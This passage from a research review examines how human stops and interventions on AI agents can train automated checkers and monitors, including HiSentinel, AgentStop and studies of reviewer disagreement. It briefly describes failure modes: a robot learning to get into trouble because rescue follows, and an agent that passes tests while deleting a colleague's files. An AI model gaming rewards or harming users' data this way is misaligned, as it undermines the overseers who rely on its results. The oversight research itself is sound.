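That makes the timing of interventions important, and people don't step in at the moment of the mistake. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three handling tasks and recorded about 200,000 steps, some 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers compared each of the robot's moves with the best available one and found that the moves were about equally good whether or not people intervened. People stepped in when the robot had stopped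 making progress over the preceding steps.

A coding agent's reviewer probably behaves in a similar way. In the failed command-line runs described earlier, the first visible sign of trouble typically came about nine steps after the decisive error. Software that marks the last action before each stop as the mistake will therefore often mark a harmless one. It is safer to save the whole run and look for the mistake afterwards, although both people and models did badly at picking the step where a run went wrong.

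Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people's corrections were worse than the actions of a well-trained robot, and worse than the demonstrations people gave when they controlled the robot from the start. Some corrections followed a different strategy from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. A robot that copied these corrections exactly could mix two strategies that each work alone.

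Their method, Q-OIL, therefore treats a correction as a hint. It gives the robot a small bonus for the corrective moves but keeps a separate estimate of how well the task itself is going. Without that separation, the bonus would also reward the moves just before the intervention, and the robot would learn to get into trouble because help follows. Q-OIL's success rate was 10–50% higher than those of competing methods. An agent trained on rescued sessions could learn the same behavior if every step of a session that ended well counted as a good example.

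### HiSentinel, a checker trained with hindsight

The closest work on coding agents is HiSentinel, the small checker whose 242 interventions on 50 software tasks came up earlier. To train it, Jiangrui Zhao and colleagues collected 6,923 points at which an agent was about to act, about a third of them from *SWE-chat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave each point one of three labels:

- **Allow**: let the action run, even if it is imperfect.
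- **Redirect**: block the action and tell the agent what to reconsider.
- **Pause**: wait for information, permission or a preference that only a person can supply.

GPT-5.5 had access to what happened next in the recorded session. It was instructed to recommend an intervention only if that would make the agent more likely to finish the task, which excludes many small faults the agent would fix itself.

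People then audited 2,252 of the proposed interventions and rejected 570 (25.3%), usually because the agent could recover from the problem, the agent was already dealing with it, or the pause came before anyone needed the missing information. The audit focused on unnecessary interventions, so it provides much less assurance about points that GPT-5.5 labelled "allow" when someone should have stepped in.

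The training used two models. A large "teacher" saw the action and what followed, and learned to judge whether an intervention was warranted. A small "student" saw only what a checker would know before the action ran. The student learned from the labels and, in cases where seeing what followed had improved the teacher's answer, from the teacher's probabilities too. The student could therefore learn to recognise early signs of trouble that becomes obvious only later.

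The researchers tested the larger of two students with three coding agents. The agent received a full description for 50 tasks and a description missing important details for another 100. For those 100, a simulated user who had the full description answered the agent's questions.

| Coding agent | Full description: alone | With HiSentinel | Details missing: alone | With HiSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
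| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

The largest gains were 14 and 10 percentage points, and the strongest agent gained the least. For Qwen3-Coder on the first set, HiSentinel turned eight failures into successes and one success into a failure. If HiSentinel had no effect, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

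More frequent intervention didn't help. An existing method that gives feedback every five steps intervened 284 times, but the researchers judged only three of those interventions useful. The method rescued one task and spoiled six.

It is less certain which part of the training mattered. Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of the 50 tasks with the full system, 17 without the teacher, and 18 with a teacher that couldn't see the future. These results could mean that the teacher's hindsight helped, but differences of four or five tasks may be mostly noise. The total also fell to 18 when the researchers let the checker reuse earlier computations, a change meant only to save time.

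HiSentinel shows that labels for when to intervene can train a useful checker, but it doesn't isolate the value of human stops. A model wrote most of the labels. The naturally occurring pauses came from moments when an agent asked its user a question, which are agent-initiated stops. A fair test of human stops would have to replace these labels with people's actual refusals and interruptions and see whether the checker improved. (The researchers also tried HiSentinel on outside tests, with more modest results.)

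### Learning from results instead

A team can also train a checker without any human decisions. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker meant to save energy on laptops by ending runs that are likely to fail. To train it, the researchers ran an agent on tasks with known answers and labelled each run by whether it succeeded. The checker uses the ten words or word fragments that the agent's model was least confident in at each step, the length of the output, and how much the agent repeats itself.

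The agent solved 94 of 500 software tasks, and a failed run used about twice as much energy as a successful one. The checker could reduce the energy wasted on failures by 18–19% while losing fewer than 5% of the successes, or at most four of the 94. But its predictions were weak. Given one run that would succeed and one that would fail, it ranked them correctly 60–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a much smaller model answering questions from the web, the checker did no better than guessing.

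Waste increased when the checker stopped runs too eagerly, because ending a run that would have succeeded wastes the energy it used. A simple limit on steps also worked well and needed no training. No software run succeeded after step 60, although the agent could take up to 100.

A big advantage of labels based on results is that they cover every completed run, including those that nobody would have thought to stop. But they are only as reliable as the definition of success. If the tests check only the login page, an agent that fixes the page but deletes a colleague's files along the way counts as a success. Human stops should add the most where people object to something the tests ignore. Where the tests already capture what people want, learning from results probably takes less work.

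### What the logs leave out

Treating a lack of intervention as approval is an easy mistake to make. *MILE* (2025) describes two earlier robot-learning methods that use the robot's own actions as examples to copy whenever nobody intervened. *MILE*'s method models when people intervene, so that the learner can draw weaker conclusions from a lack of intervention.

In coding, the lack of an interruption is especially weak evidence that the agent did well. In the data that Baumann and colleagues collected, users objected in their next message to 48% of the Claude Code turns they had allowed to finish. Software that labelled every uninterrupted turn "good" would mislabel many of them.

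A user keeping an agent's code isn't a clear sign of approval either. In sessions where agents wrote virtually all the committed code, 65.0% of the lines they produced ended up in the project, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents wrote it together. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agents may have written better code in the first kind of session, or the users may have checked it less carefully. Those sessions also had a higher rate of security flaws, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

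When a reviewer stops an action, nobody sees what it would have done. If a developer refuses a safe database command, the log records her refusal but not that it was a mistake. A checker trained on that log will learn to refuse safe commands too. Jiangrui Zhao and colleagues have a similar problem because each of their recorded sessions shows what happened after only one choice. Their labels are therefore judgments about whether another choice would have gone better.

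A team can fill part of this gap later, when no agent is waiting. It can restore a sealed copy of the project to its state before the stop, then run the agent several times with the action allowed and several times with it blocked. If the task succeeds in eight of ten runs with the action and seven of ten without it, the stop probably prevented little. This works for code and files but not for an email to a customer, where a second reviewer's opinion may be the best evidence available.

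The reasons for stops also vary. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by their apparent cause:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The requirements had changed | 5% |

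These common reasons account for 68% of interruptions. Of every 1,000 interruptions, only about 320 supplied a correction or a missing fact. Another 170 were about the agent being slow or excessive, which may be a fair complaint but doesn't mean that its next action was dangerous. At least 190 involved no obvious fault. An agent that learned to avoid what it was doing in those cases would get worse. For example, it might avoid the last step before a developer takes over to run her own tests.

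Claude inferred these reasons from the sessions, and the users didn't confirm them. When a person interrupts without typing anything, a classifier has very little evidence of why, so it would be better to ask the person.

### What to record

A useful record lets someone who wasn't there judge the stop later. It needs five things:

| Field | What to save | Example from the login repair |
|---|---|---|
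| State | The request, standing instructions, steps so far and version of the code | The agent has traced the fault to old login sessions |
| Proposed action | The exact plan, command or change that the person stopped | Delete every stored session |
| Reason | A choice from a short list, with room for a comment | "Too broad: this would log out every customer" |
| Alternative | What the person wanted instead, if anything | Delete only sessions created before the last update |
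| Later outcome | What the agent did next and whether the work held up | The narrower fix passed, with no complaints after two weeks |

Anthropic's categories, plus "dangerous", "outside the request" and "clicked by mistake", would make a good starting list of reasons. A reviewer who answers 200 prompts a day and refuses 3% would have six refusals to explain, which would take two minutes at 20 seconds each.

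The alternative is the most valuable field for training because it pairs the rejected action with a better one. After HiSentinel was trained on 800 similar pairs, made up of better and worse messages to agents, the share of its messages that gave the agent something it could act on rose from 65.8% to 73.5%. Reviewers should still be free to leave the field blank, since many people can tell that a command is wrong without knowing the right one, and an invented answer would be worse than none.

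The software should also save what the reviewer saw and how long she took, because a refusal after half a second may be a slip and an approval that fast involves hardly any judgment. To estimate how often people stop good actions or approve bad ones, the team needs the same record for a random sample of approvals, and a second person to judge some of the refusals and some of the approvals. Otherwise the team will have detailed evidence about the 3% of prompts that people refuse and almost none about the 97% they approve.

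Full records can contain passwords and personal details. Baumann and colleagues ran software to remove names, email addresses and credentials from their sessions before releasing them. A company should do the same before it trains a model on its own logs, since the model may repeat its training data. If the team wants to replay a session, it has to keep some of the removed information in a restricted copy.

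### An equal-budget test

To find out whether stops are unusually valuable, a team has to compare them with other uses of the same reviewing time. That includes the time spent on approvals, because reviewers have to read every prompt to find the few they refuse.

How people review makes a big difference to what they accomplish in the same amount of time. Suppose a team has 40 hours. It could spend them on ordinary permission prompts at 15 seconds each, with 1% of actions bad and the catch and refusal rates used above. Or it could spend five minutes on each alert from an automated check like the one in the earlier 100,000-action example, where 19% of alerts were real. The table assumes that reviewers taking this more careful approach catch 60% of bad actions and wrongly stop 5% of good ones.

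| | Quick prompts | Careful review of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 9,600 | 480 |
| Bad actions among them | 96 | 91 |
| Bad actions stopped | 13 | 55 |
| Good actions stopped | 285 | 19 |
| Share of stops that were right | 4% | 74% |

The second method produces a quarter as many stops but four times as many correct ones. But reviewers see only the actions that the automated check already flags, so their stops can't help it catch the dangers it misses. Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time checking randomly chosen actions.

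For the experiment itself, the team would divide equal amounts of expert time among several kinds of data:

- stops, with the full record, from ordinary work
- careful verdicts on randomly chosen actions
- written corrections of finished work

It would then train the same small checker separately on each. It would also train two versions that need no new expert time, one on task results and one on labels from a model. The team would test all five on the same new tasks, some with planted errors, and compare the checkers on how many tasks the agent finishes, how many planted errors they catch, and how often they stop good actions. It should fix the rate of false stops in advance, because a checker can always catch more errors by stopping the agent more often.

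The stops should do better than the verdicts on random actions if people notice things in live work that they would miss in a labelling exercise. If the two do equally well, stops are still worth saving as a by-product of review, but there is no reason to make people approve more prompts just to collect stops. If a model's labels do as well as either, expert time is better spent auditing those labels, as Jiangrui Zhao and colleagues did.

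The test would have to be much larger than HiSentinel's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 44% in the share of tasks finished, it would need about 190 tasks per checker, if each checker gets an independent set of tasks. Detecting a rise from 39% to 44% would take about 1,500 per checker. Giving every checker the same tasks would reduce those numbers. The agents can run the tasks without supervision in a sealed environment, so the larger test would take more computing time but little extra expert time.

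## Testing whether stop decisions carry over to other people and fields

A checker trained on which actions one person stops will help another person only if both would stop roughly the same actions. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder of old records, and one reviewer approves while another refuses. The reviewer who refuses may know that the folder holds the only copy. Or she may work in a hospital, where a lost record can harm a patient, while the other reviewer works on a game. Or they may agree about the danger but accept different amounts of risk.

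The log shows one approval and one refusal in each case, but whether to copy the refusal depends on the reason for it. If she knew a fact that he didn't, his checker should copy her refusal. If she refused because of the hospital setting, other hospitals should copy it and the game studio shouldn't. If she is just more cautious, copying her would interrupt him for no benefit that he values.

### A model of the stop threshold

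A person who weighs costs consistently stops an action when the expected loss from allowing it exceeds the expected cost of stopping it. As before, p is the chance that the action is bad, L is the loss that a stop averts and D is the cost of a false stop. Let w be the weight the person puts on losses, with 1 meaning face value. She stops the action when w·p·L is greater than (1 − p)·D, which rearranges to:

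p / (1 − p) > D / (w·L)

The right-hand side is her stop threshold, written as odds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log threshold = shared part + personal part + field part + interaction

The shared part is the average across everyone. The personal part comes from w, and the field part comes from D and L. The interaction covers whatever is left, such as when a person is relaxed about code but unusually strict about money.

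Suppose a false stop costs $10, and a bad action costs $100 in a test project and $1,000 in payroll. Two people would then stop an action once its chance of being bad passed these levels:

| | Test project | Payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Counts losses at face value | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Counts losses double | 4.8% | 0.5% |

The cautious person's threshold odds are half the other person's in both fields, so this example has no interaction.

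A person's knowledge changes their estimate of p, the chance of harm, but not the threshold they compare it with. Two people with identical thresholds will still disagree about whether to stop if one puts p at 0.2% and the other at 20%.

Pooled data can teach some of the four parts much better than others:

| Part | Data that can teach it |
|---|---|
| Shared | Decisions from many people in many fields |
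| Field | Decisions from several people in that field |
| Personal | That person's own decisions, with the pool as a starting point |
| Interaction | The same person's decisions in several fields |

If the data include only one lawyer and she stops agents often, nobody can tell whether the cause is legal work or her own habits. Adding more lawyers solves that problem. But most people work in one field, so ordinary work logs can't show whether someone is cautious in general or only in that field.

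The model also treats w as a fixed number, but people tend to give rare disasters more weight than the odds justify. In preliminary robot-navigation experiments, *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that learning algorithms that ignored this tendency inferred people's preferences less accurately. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that attitudes to risk are hard to measure reliably and vary from one domain to another, which suggests the interaction may be large.

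### Intervention styles among users of web agents

To study how people differ, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people each complete 20 web tasks with an agent. The researchers set ten of the tasks and participants chose the other ten. The researchers measured how often each person intervened, how much of the work the person did, when the interventions came, and whether the person handed control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted the participants into four groups:

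| Group | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Hands-off | Lets the agent finish almost everything |
| Collaborative | Intervenes selectively and fairly early, then hands control back |
| Hands-on | Intervenes often and takes turns with the agent |
| Takeover | Intervenes rarely and late, then tends to keep control |

Everyone did the same ten assigned tasks, so differences in the work explain only some of this variation. But the researchers set the algorithm to produce four groups, so it would have done so whatever the data looked like. With 20 people, the groups average five members.

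Participants also intervened for different reasons. Some stepped in because they had never told the agent which brand of toothpaste they wanted. Only they knew this, so the agent could not have learned it from other people's data.

Guo and colleagues trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. They report accuracy gains of 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over untrained models, but the untrained models did extremely badly, and one of them predicted an intervention at nearly every step. The best trained model was right at 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention. It was still more useful than that rule because it caught 8 of the 37 interventions in the test set, with 8 false alarms.

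The researchers then trained a smaller model further on each group's data, leaving out the hands-off group because it had no interventions to learn from. The models tuned to hands-on and collaborative users timed their predictions best for their own groups. For takeover users, the hands-on model did better than the takeover model, probably because the takeover data contained only 11 interventions. Matching a person's style seems to help if there are enough examples of that style. But Guo and colleagues divided the data by task rather than by person, so the same people could appear in both training and testing, and the results don't show how well the models would predict interventions by people who weren't in the training data.

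In a follow-up, 16 users tried an agent that asked for help only when it expected the user to intervene. Their ratings were 36.8% higher than those for the earlier agent. Only four of the 16 had been in the original study, so the comparison is mostly between different people.

### Predicting which permissions people will give

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with which tools. Participants' decisions varied with what they knew and with the field. When a tool requested data it didn't need, they refused 62.5% of the time if they recognised this and about 22% of the time if they thought the data was necessary. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests in entertainment and 22.2% in finance.

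The researchers then tried to predict 7,563 firm decisions ("always" or "never") by 181 of the participants:

| Information about the participant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Age, education, attitudes to AI and privacy, but no past decisions | 66.9% |
| The same, plus decisions on one to four queries | 77.7% |
| All available past decisions | 84.4% |
| Decisions by people with similar histories | 83.3% |
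| Both of the last two | 85.1% |

Participants allowed 69.3% of these requests, so a rule that allowed everything would have been slightly more accurate than the prediction made without past decisions. But the prediction would have refused most of the requests that people wanted refused. Adding a handful of the person's own decisions raised the prediction's accuracy by almost 11 points. Once a long personal history was available, adding other people's decisions raised it by only 0.7 points.

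This is weaker evidence for pooling than the 83.3% suggests, because the software needs a person's own decisions to find people like them. As in the web study, every participant's other answers were available for training. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody's real data was at stake.

Predictions for one participant were right only 49% of the time. This person shared data freely for travel but tended to refuse for shopping, although participants as a group treated the two domains much alike. Neither the person's average nor the domain's average would have revealed this interaction between person and domain. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which re-examines the data, reports that few requests received the same verdict from everyone and favours predictions for each user in each context over global defaults.

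An assistant could also predict only when it is confident. The combined method was right 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of decisions it was most confident about. The person would still have to answer the rest.

### Learning one person's tolerance over time

Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, describes software that learns a single supervisor's tolerance from her approvals and denials. It gives each action, in its context, a score f, and assumes that:

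chance of approval = Φ(f)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any score into a probability. The software allows actions that she would very probably approve, blocks those she would very probably deny, and asks her about the rest. Each answer also changes the scores of similar actions, so if she refuses a command that deletes a database table, the software becomes less likely to allow one that empties it. Recent answers count more than old ones because people's tolerance changes as they gain experience.

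Ou tested the method on a simulated supervisor who made 1,500 decisions. In the middle phase, the software decided 68% of actions by itself and got 97.3% of those right. A version that learned about each tool separately was right 69% of the time. The software had never asked about one kind of file edit, but it inferred the correct decision from similar cases 98.7% of the time.

Asking about the actions with the most uncertain answers taught the software no more than asking about random ones, and possibly less. Once the software becomes confident about a type of action, it stops asking about it, so it never learns if the supervisor changes her mind. Adding a few random questions would fix this, much as random audits do for released work.

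The method treats every approval as tolerance of risk, but a real supervisor may also approve a command through inattention, which the simulation leaves out. Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through, so software trained on their approvals would treat them as accepting almost any risk and stop asking them. Planted errors could show whether an approval reflects tolerance or inattention. Ou notes that no public dataset follows one supervisor's decisions over time, so nobody has yet tested the method on a real person's record. *Hedwig* (2026), a coding agent that adjusts its autonomy to each developer, is based on the same idea that general defaults often don't suit a particular person and project. Its design draws on a survey of 21 programmers.

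### How professionals in different fields treat agents' work

The best evidence from outside software comes from *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the screens of 50 professionals from 40 occupations, including architects, attorneys and audio engineers, as they worked with agents on problems from their own jobs. Annotators labelled 692 responses to the agents' output. The professionals adopted 65.9% of outputs unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%.

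The share of outputs adopted unchanged ranged from 57% in legal work to 79% in the sciences and in computing. Lawyers modified 41% of outputs, about twice the share in any other field. That leaves only about 2% rejected outright, far below the average. A log of rejections alone would therefore make lawyers look like the least cautious group in the study, even though they were the least willing to use an agent's work unchanged. Comparisons between fields should count corrections as well as stops.

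Hayati and colleagues present these as patterns in their data rather than comparisons between whole professions. With 50 people spread over ten sectors, a few individuals can determine a sector's figure. Each participant alternated between working alone and using the agent in a similar rhythm across two sessions (a correlation of 0.59), so their habits were fairly stable. But each person stayed in one occupation, so their field may explain part of that stability.

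Many of the rejections also had nothing to do with risk. One participant abandoned a generated video because its sound was unusable. Another rejection came after ChatGPT said it couldn't make videos.

The researchers asked AI models to predict how the person would respond each time. They scored the predictions of rejection by F1, which combines the share of rejections a model predicts with the share of its predicted rejections that are correct. Four leading commercial models scored between 0.13 and 0.25, below the 0.26 they would have scored by predicting that people would reject everything. The models hadn't been trained on these professionals' decisions, so the test shows that general ability isn't enough to anticipate rejections. It doesn't show whether training on one field's decisions would help in another.

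### HiSentinel outside its training data

HiSentinel, the small checker trained with hindsight, has faced two outside tests. Jiangrui Zhao and colleagues compared it with several other ways of prompting the same small model without their training. These are the results for the smaller version, which has 0.6 billion parameters:

| Test | What the checker has to do | Measure | HiSentinel | Best result without its training |
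|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own test set | Choose allow, redirect or pause for one action | Macro-F1 | 80.0 | 30.2 |
| RootSE | Find the decisive error in a failed coding run | Exact step found | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| R-Judge (programming cases) | Call a whole record safe or unsafe | Balanced accuracy | 65.1% | 60.7% |

The scores in the fourth column (about 80, 65 and 10) aren't directly comparable, because the three tests use different tasks and measures. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the checker's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records, so a coin toss scores 50%. RootSE requires picking one step out of a whole run. In a run of 27 steps, a random guess would be right less than 4% of the time, so 9.8% is well above chance but would rarely be useful.

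The improvement over the same model without HiSentinel's training is a fairer guide, and it suggests that little of what the checker learned carried over to other tests. The improvement was about 50 percentage points on HiSentinel's own test, but 6 on RootSE and 4 on R-Judge. The RootSE percentages are consistent with a test of 102 cases, in which the trained model would have answered ten correctly and the untrained model four. With the larger, 1.7-billion-parameter version, one of the untrained methods matched HiSentinel on R-Judge, at 66.1%.

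HiSentinel's low score on R-Judge may also come partly from the two using different definitions of "bad". Zhao and colleagues trained HiSentinel to help agents finish tasks, so it would likely allow an unsafe action that gets the task done. A hospital that borrowed a software company's checker could have the same problem.

The checker transferred better to other coding agents. The larger version raised the success rates of all three agents in the earlier comparison. The smaller one helped both agents it supervised, raising Qwen3-Coder from 30% to 36% of the fully described tasks and Devstral from 20% to 26%. Supervision also increased running costs, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger checker together processed 58% more text per task than Sonnet alone. These tests changed only the supervised agent. The work was still software, and the standard for intervening was still the one that GPT-5.5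 and the human auditors had applied, so the results don't show whether the checker would suit other people or professions.

### Keeping the data private or pooling it

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, argue for keeping such data within one organisation. Their company, Pheo, developed ADAPT, a system that stores every correction inside the organisation that made it. In their view, training on many people's feedback fits a model to a population, when a business wants it to follow a particular professional's method. Local records also let the organisation trace each update to a specific correction, and the agent can use recent corrections within hours, without retraining. Confidentiality is a further reason, since recordings of clinical or coaching sessions raise questions of consent even before they are shared.

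ADAPT extends an agent's freedom one skill at a time. The agent moves up a level if the share of its outputs that people correct is below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier, and if a person authorises the change. Read literally, the requirement that the share fall would hold back an agent that never needed correcting. The agent moves down automatically when corrections become too frequent. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that corrections can also become rare because a reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting errors from time to time.

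The evidence is a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per test. The average score given by an AI judge rose from 0.717 with plain document retrieval to 0.957 after the system converted the professional's materials into explicit guidance. Two of the judge's six criteria were how well the output matched the expert's method and voice, so material from that expert was bound to raise the score. The pilot included no comparison with pooled data.

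Pooling decisions across people is most useful when one person has made few of them. Suppose people in general stop a certain type of action 10% of the time, and one reviewer would stop it 20% of the time. The pooled figure is off by ten percentage points for her, however much data goes into it. An estimate from n of her own decisions has a typical error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / n), which falls to ten points at 16 decisions and four points at 100. Her own record therefore becomes the better guide after about three weeks if she sees such an action every working day, but only after 16 years if she sees one a year. The actions that matter most, such as deleting a production database, are usually this rare.

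Organisations can share their estimates of p and still set their own thresholds. A command that wipes a disk does so in every company, so records of what actions did, with private details removed, are useful for a shared estimate. Losses and tolerance differ between organisations, so each can choose its own threshold. Pooling the raw stop decisions would mix p with those thresholds, and the resulting checker might be too strict for the game studio and too lax for the hospital.

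### Measuring how far practitioners agree

Before training anything, an organisation can have several practitioners judge the same cases. Their rate of agreement is misleading by itself, because most actions are acceptable and people will often agree by approving them.

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 actions. Each stops ten, and five of those are the same. They agree on 90 actions, made up of five stops and 85 approvals. But two people who each stopped ten at random would agree on 82 on average: one that both stopped and 81 that both approved. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance:

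kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

People can disagree about when to interrupt an agent even when they use the same rubric. For *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators applied one rubric to the same 56 actions. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. The two who agreed most gave the same answer on 48 of the 56 actions (86%), but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.35. Another pair's kappa was −0.18, which is worse than chance. One annotator mostly wanted the agent to ask for clarification, while another mostly wanted it to reconsider.

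Other studies found more agreement. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators judged 156 scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for any number of judges, was 0.54 for whether the agent should act or hold back, and 0.44 when annotators also had to choose among three ways of holding back. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), alpha reached 0.74. Its annotators had full definitions on screen and answered narrower questions, such as whether an action was safe, and the researchers dropped eight ambiguous samples.

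A low score doesn't reveal which of the three reasons is responsible, but a team can find out by repeating the exercise in stages:

1. Practitioners judge each case with only the information a reviewer normally sees.
2. They judge it again after everyone has read the same facts about what the action would do. Disagreement that disappears came from knowledge.
3. They judge it once more with the setting and the size of the possible loss stated. Disagreement that disappears now came from different assumptions about the consequences.
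4. Some weeks later, each person repeats a few cases. Where people contradict their own earlier answers, the difference is noise.

The remaining disagreement mostly reflects differences in tolerance. Some cases should also put the same action in several settings, such as deleting a duplicate record at a photo archive, a law firm and a hospital. Each person then makes decisions in several fields, which is necessary to estimate the interaction. If twelve practitioners each spend two minutes on 100 cases, the first stage would take 40 hours in total.

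### Leaving out one person or one field

The team can use the same judgments to test a checker directly. It trains the checker on judgments from 11 of the 12 practitioners, tests it on the twelfth's, and repeats this until each practitioner has been left out once. It then trains on two fields and tests on the third, again leaving out each in turn. If each practitioner belongs to one field, removing a field also removes its people, so the team should compare the result with what happens when it removes the same number of people from the other fields.

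These scores should be compared with those of three other checkers. The first never stops anything, and is included because the web study's best model was only as accurate as that. The second is trained on some of the left-out person's own decisions. The third is tested with the usual random split, in which everyone's decisions appear in both the training and test data.

If leaving out a person's decisions barely lowers the score, the checker relies mostly on patterns people share, and the organisation can give new staff the common checker. If the score drops but 10 or 20 of the person's own decisions restore it, the checker needs a short adjustment period for each user. If the score drops much further when a whole field is left out, a new field needs its own examples, and more data from the old fields won't replace them.

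For these conclusions, the number of people matters more than the number of judgments. If the checker works acceptably for all 12 practitioners, the team can be 95% confident only that it would fail for fewer than 22% of similar people. Getting that figure below 10% would take 29 people without a failure. Success in all three fields would rule out only failure rates above 63%, so a team that takes its checker into a fourth field still has to test it there.
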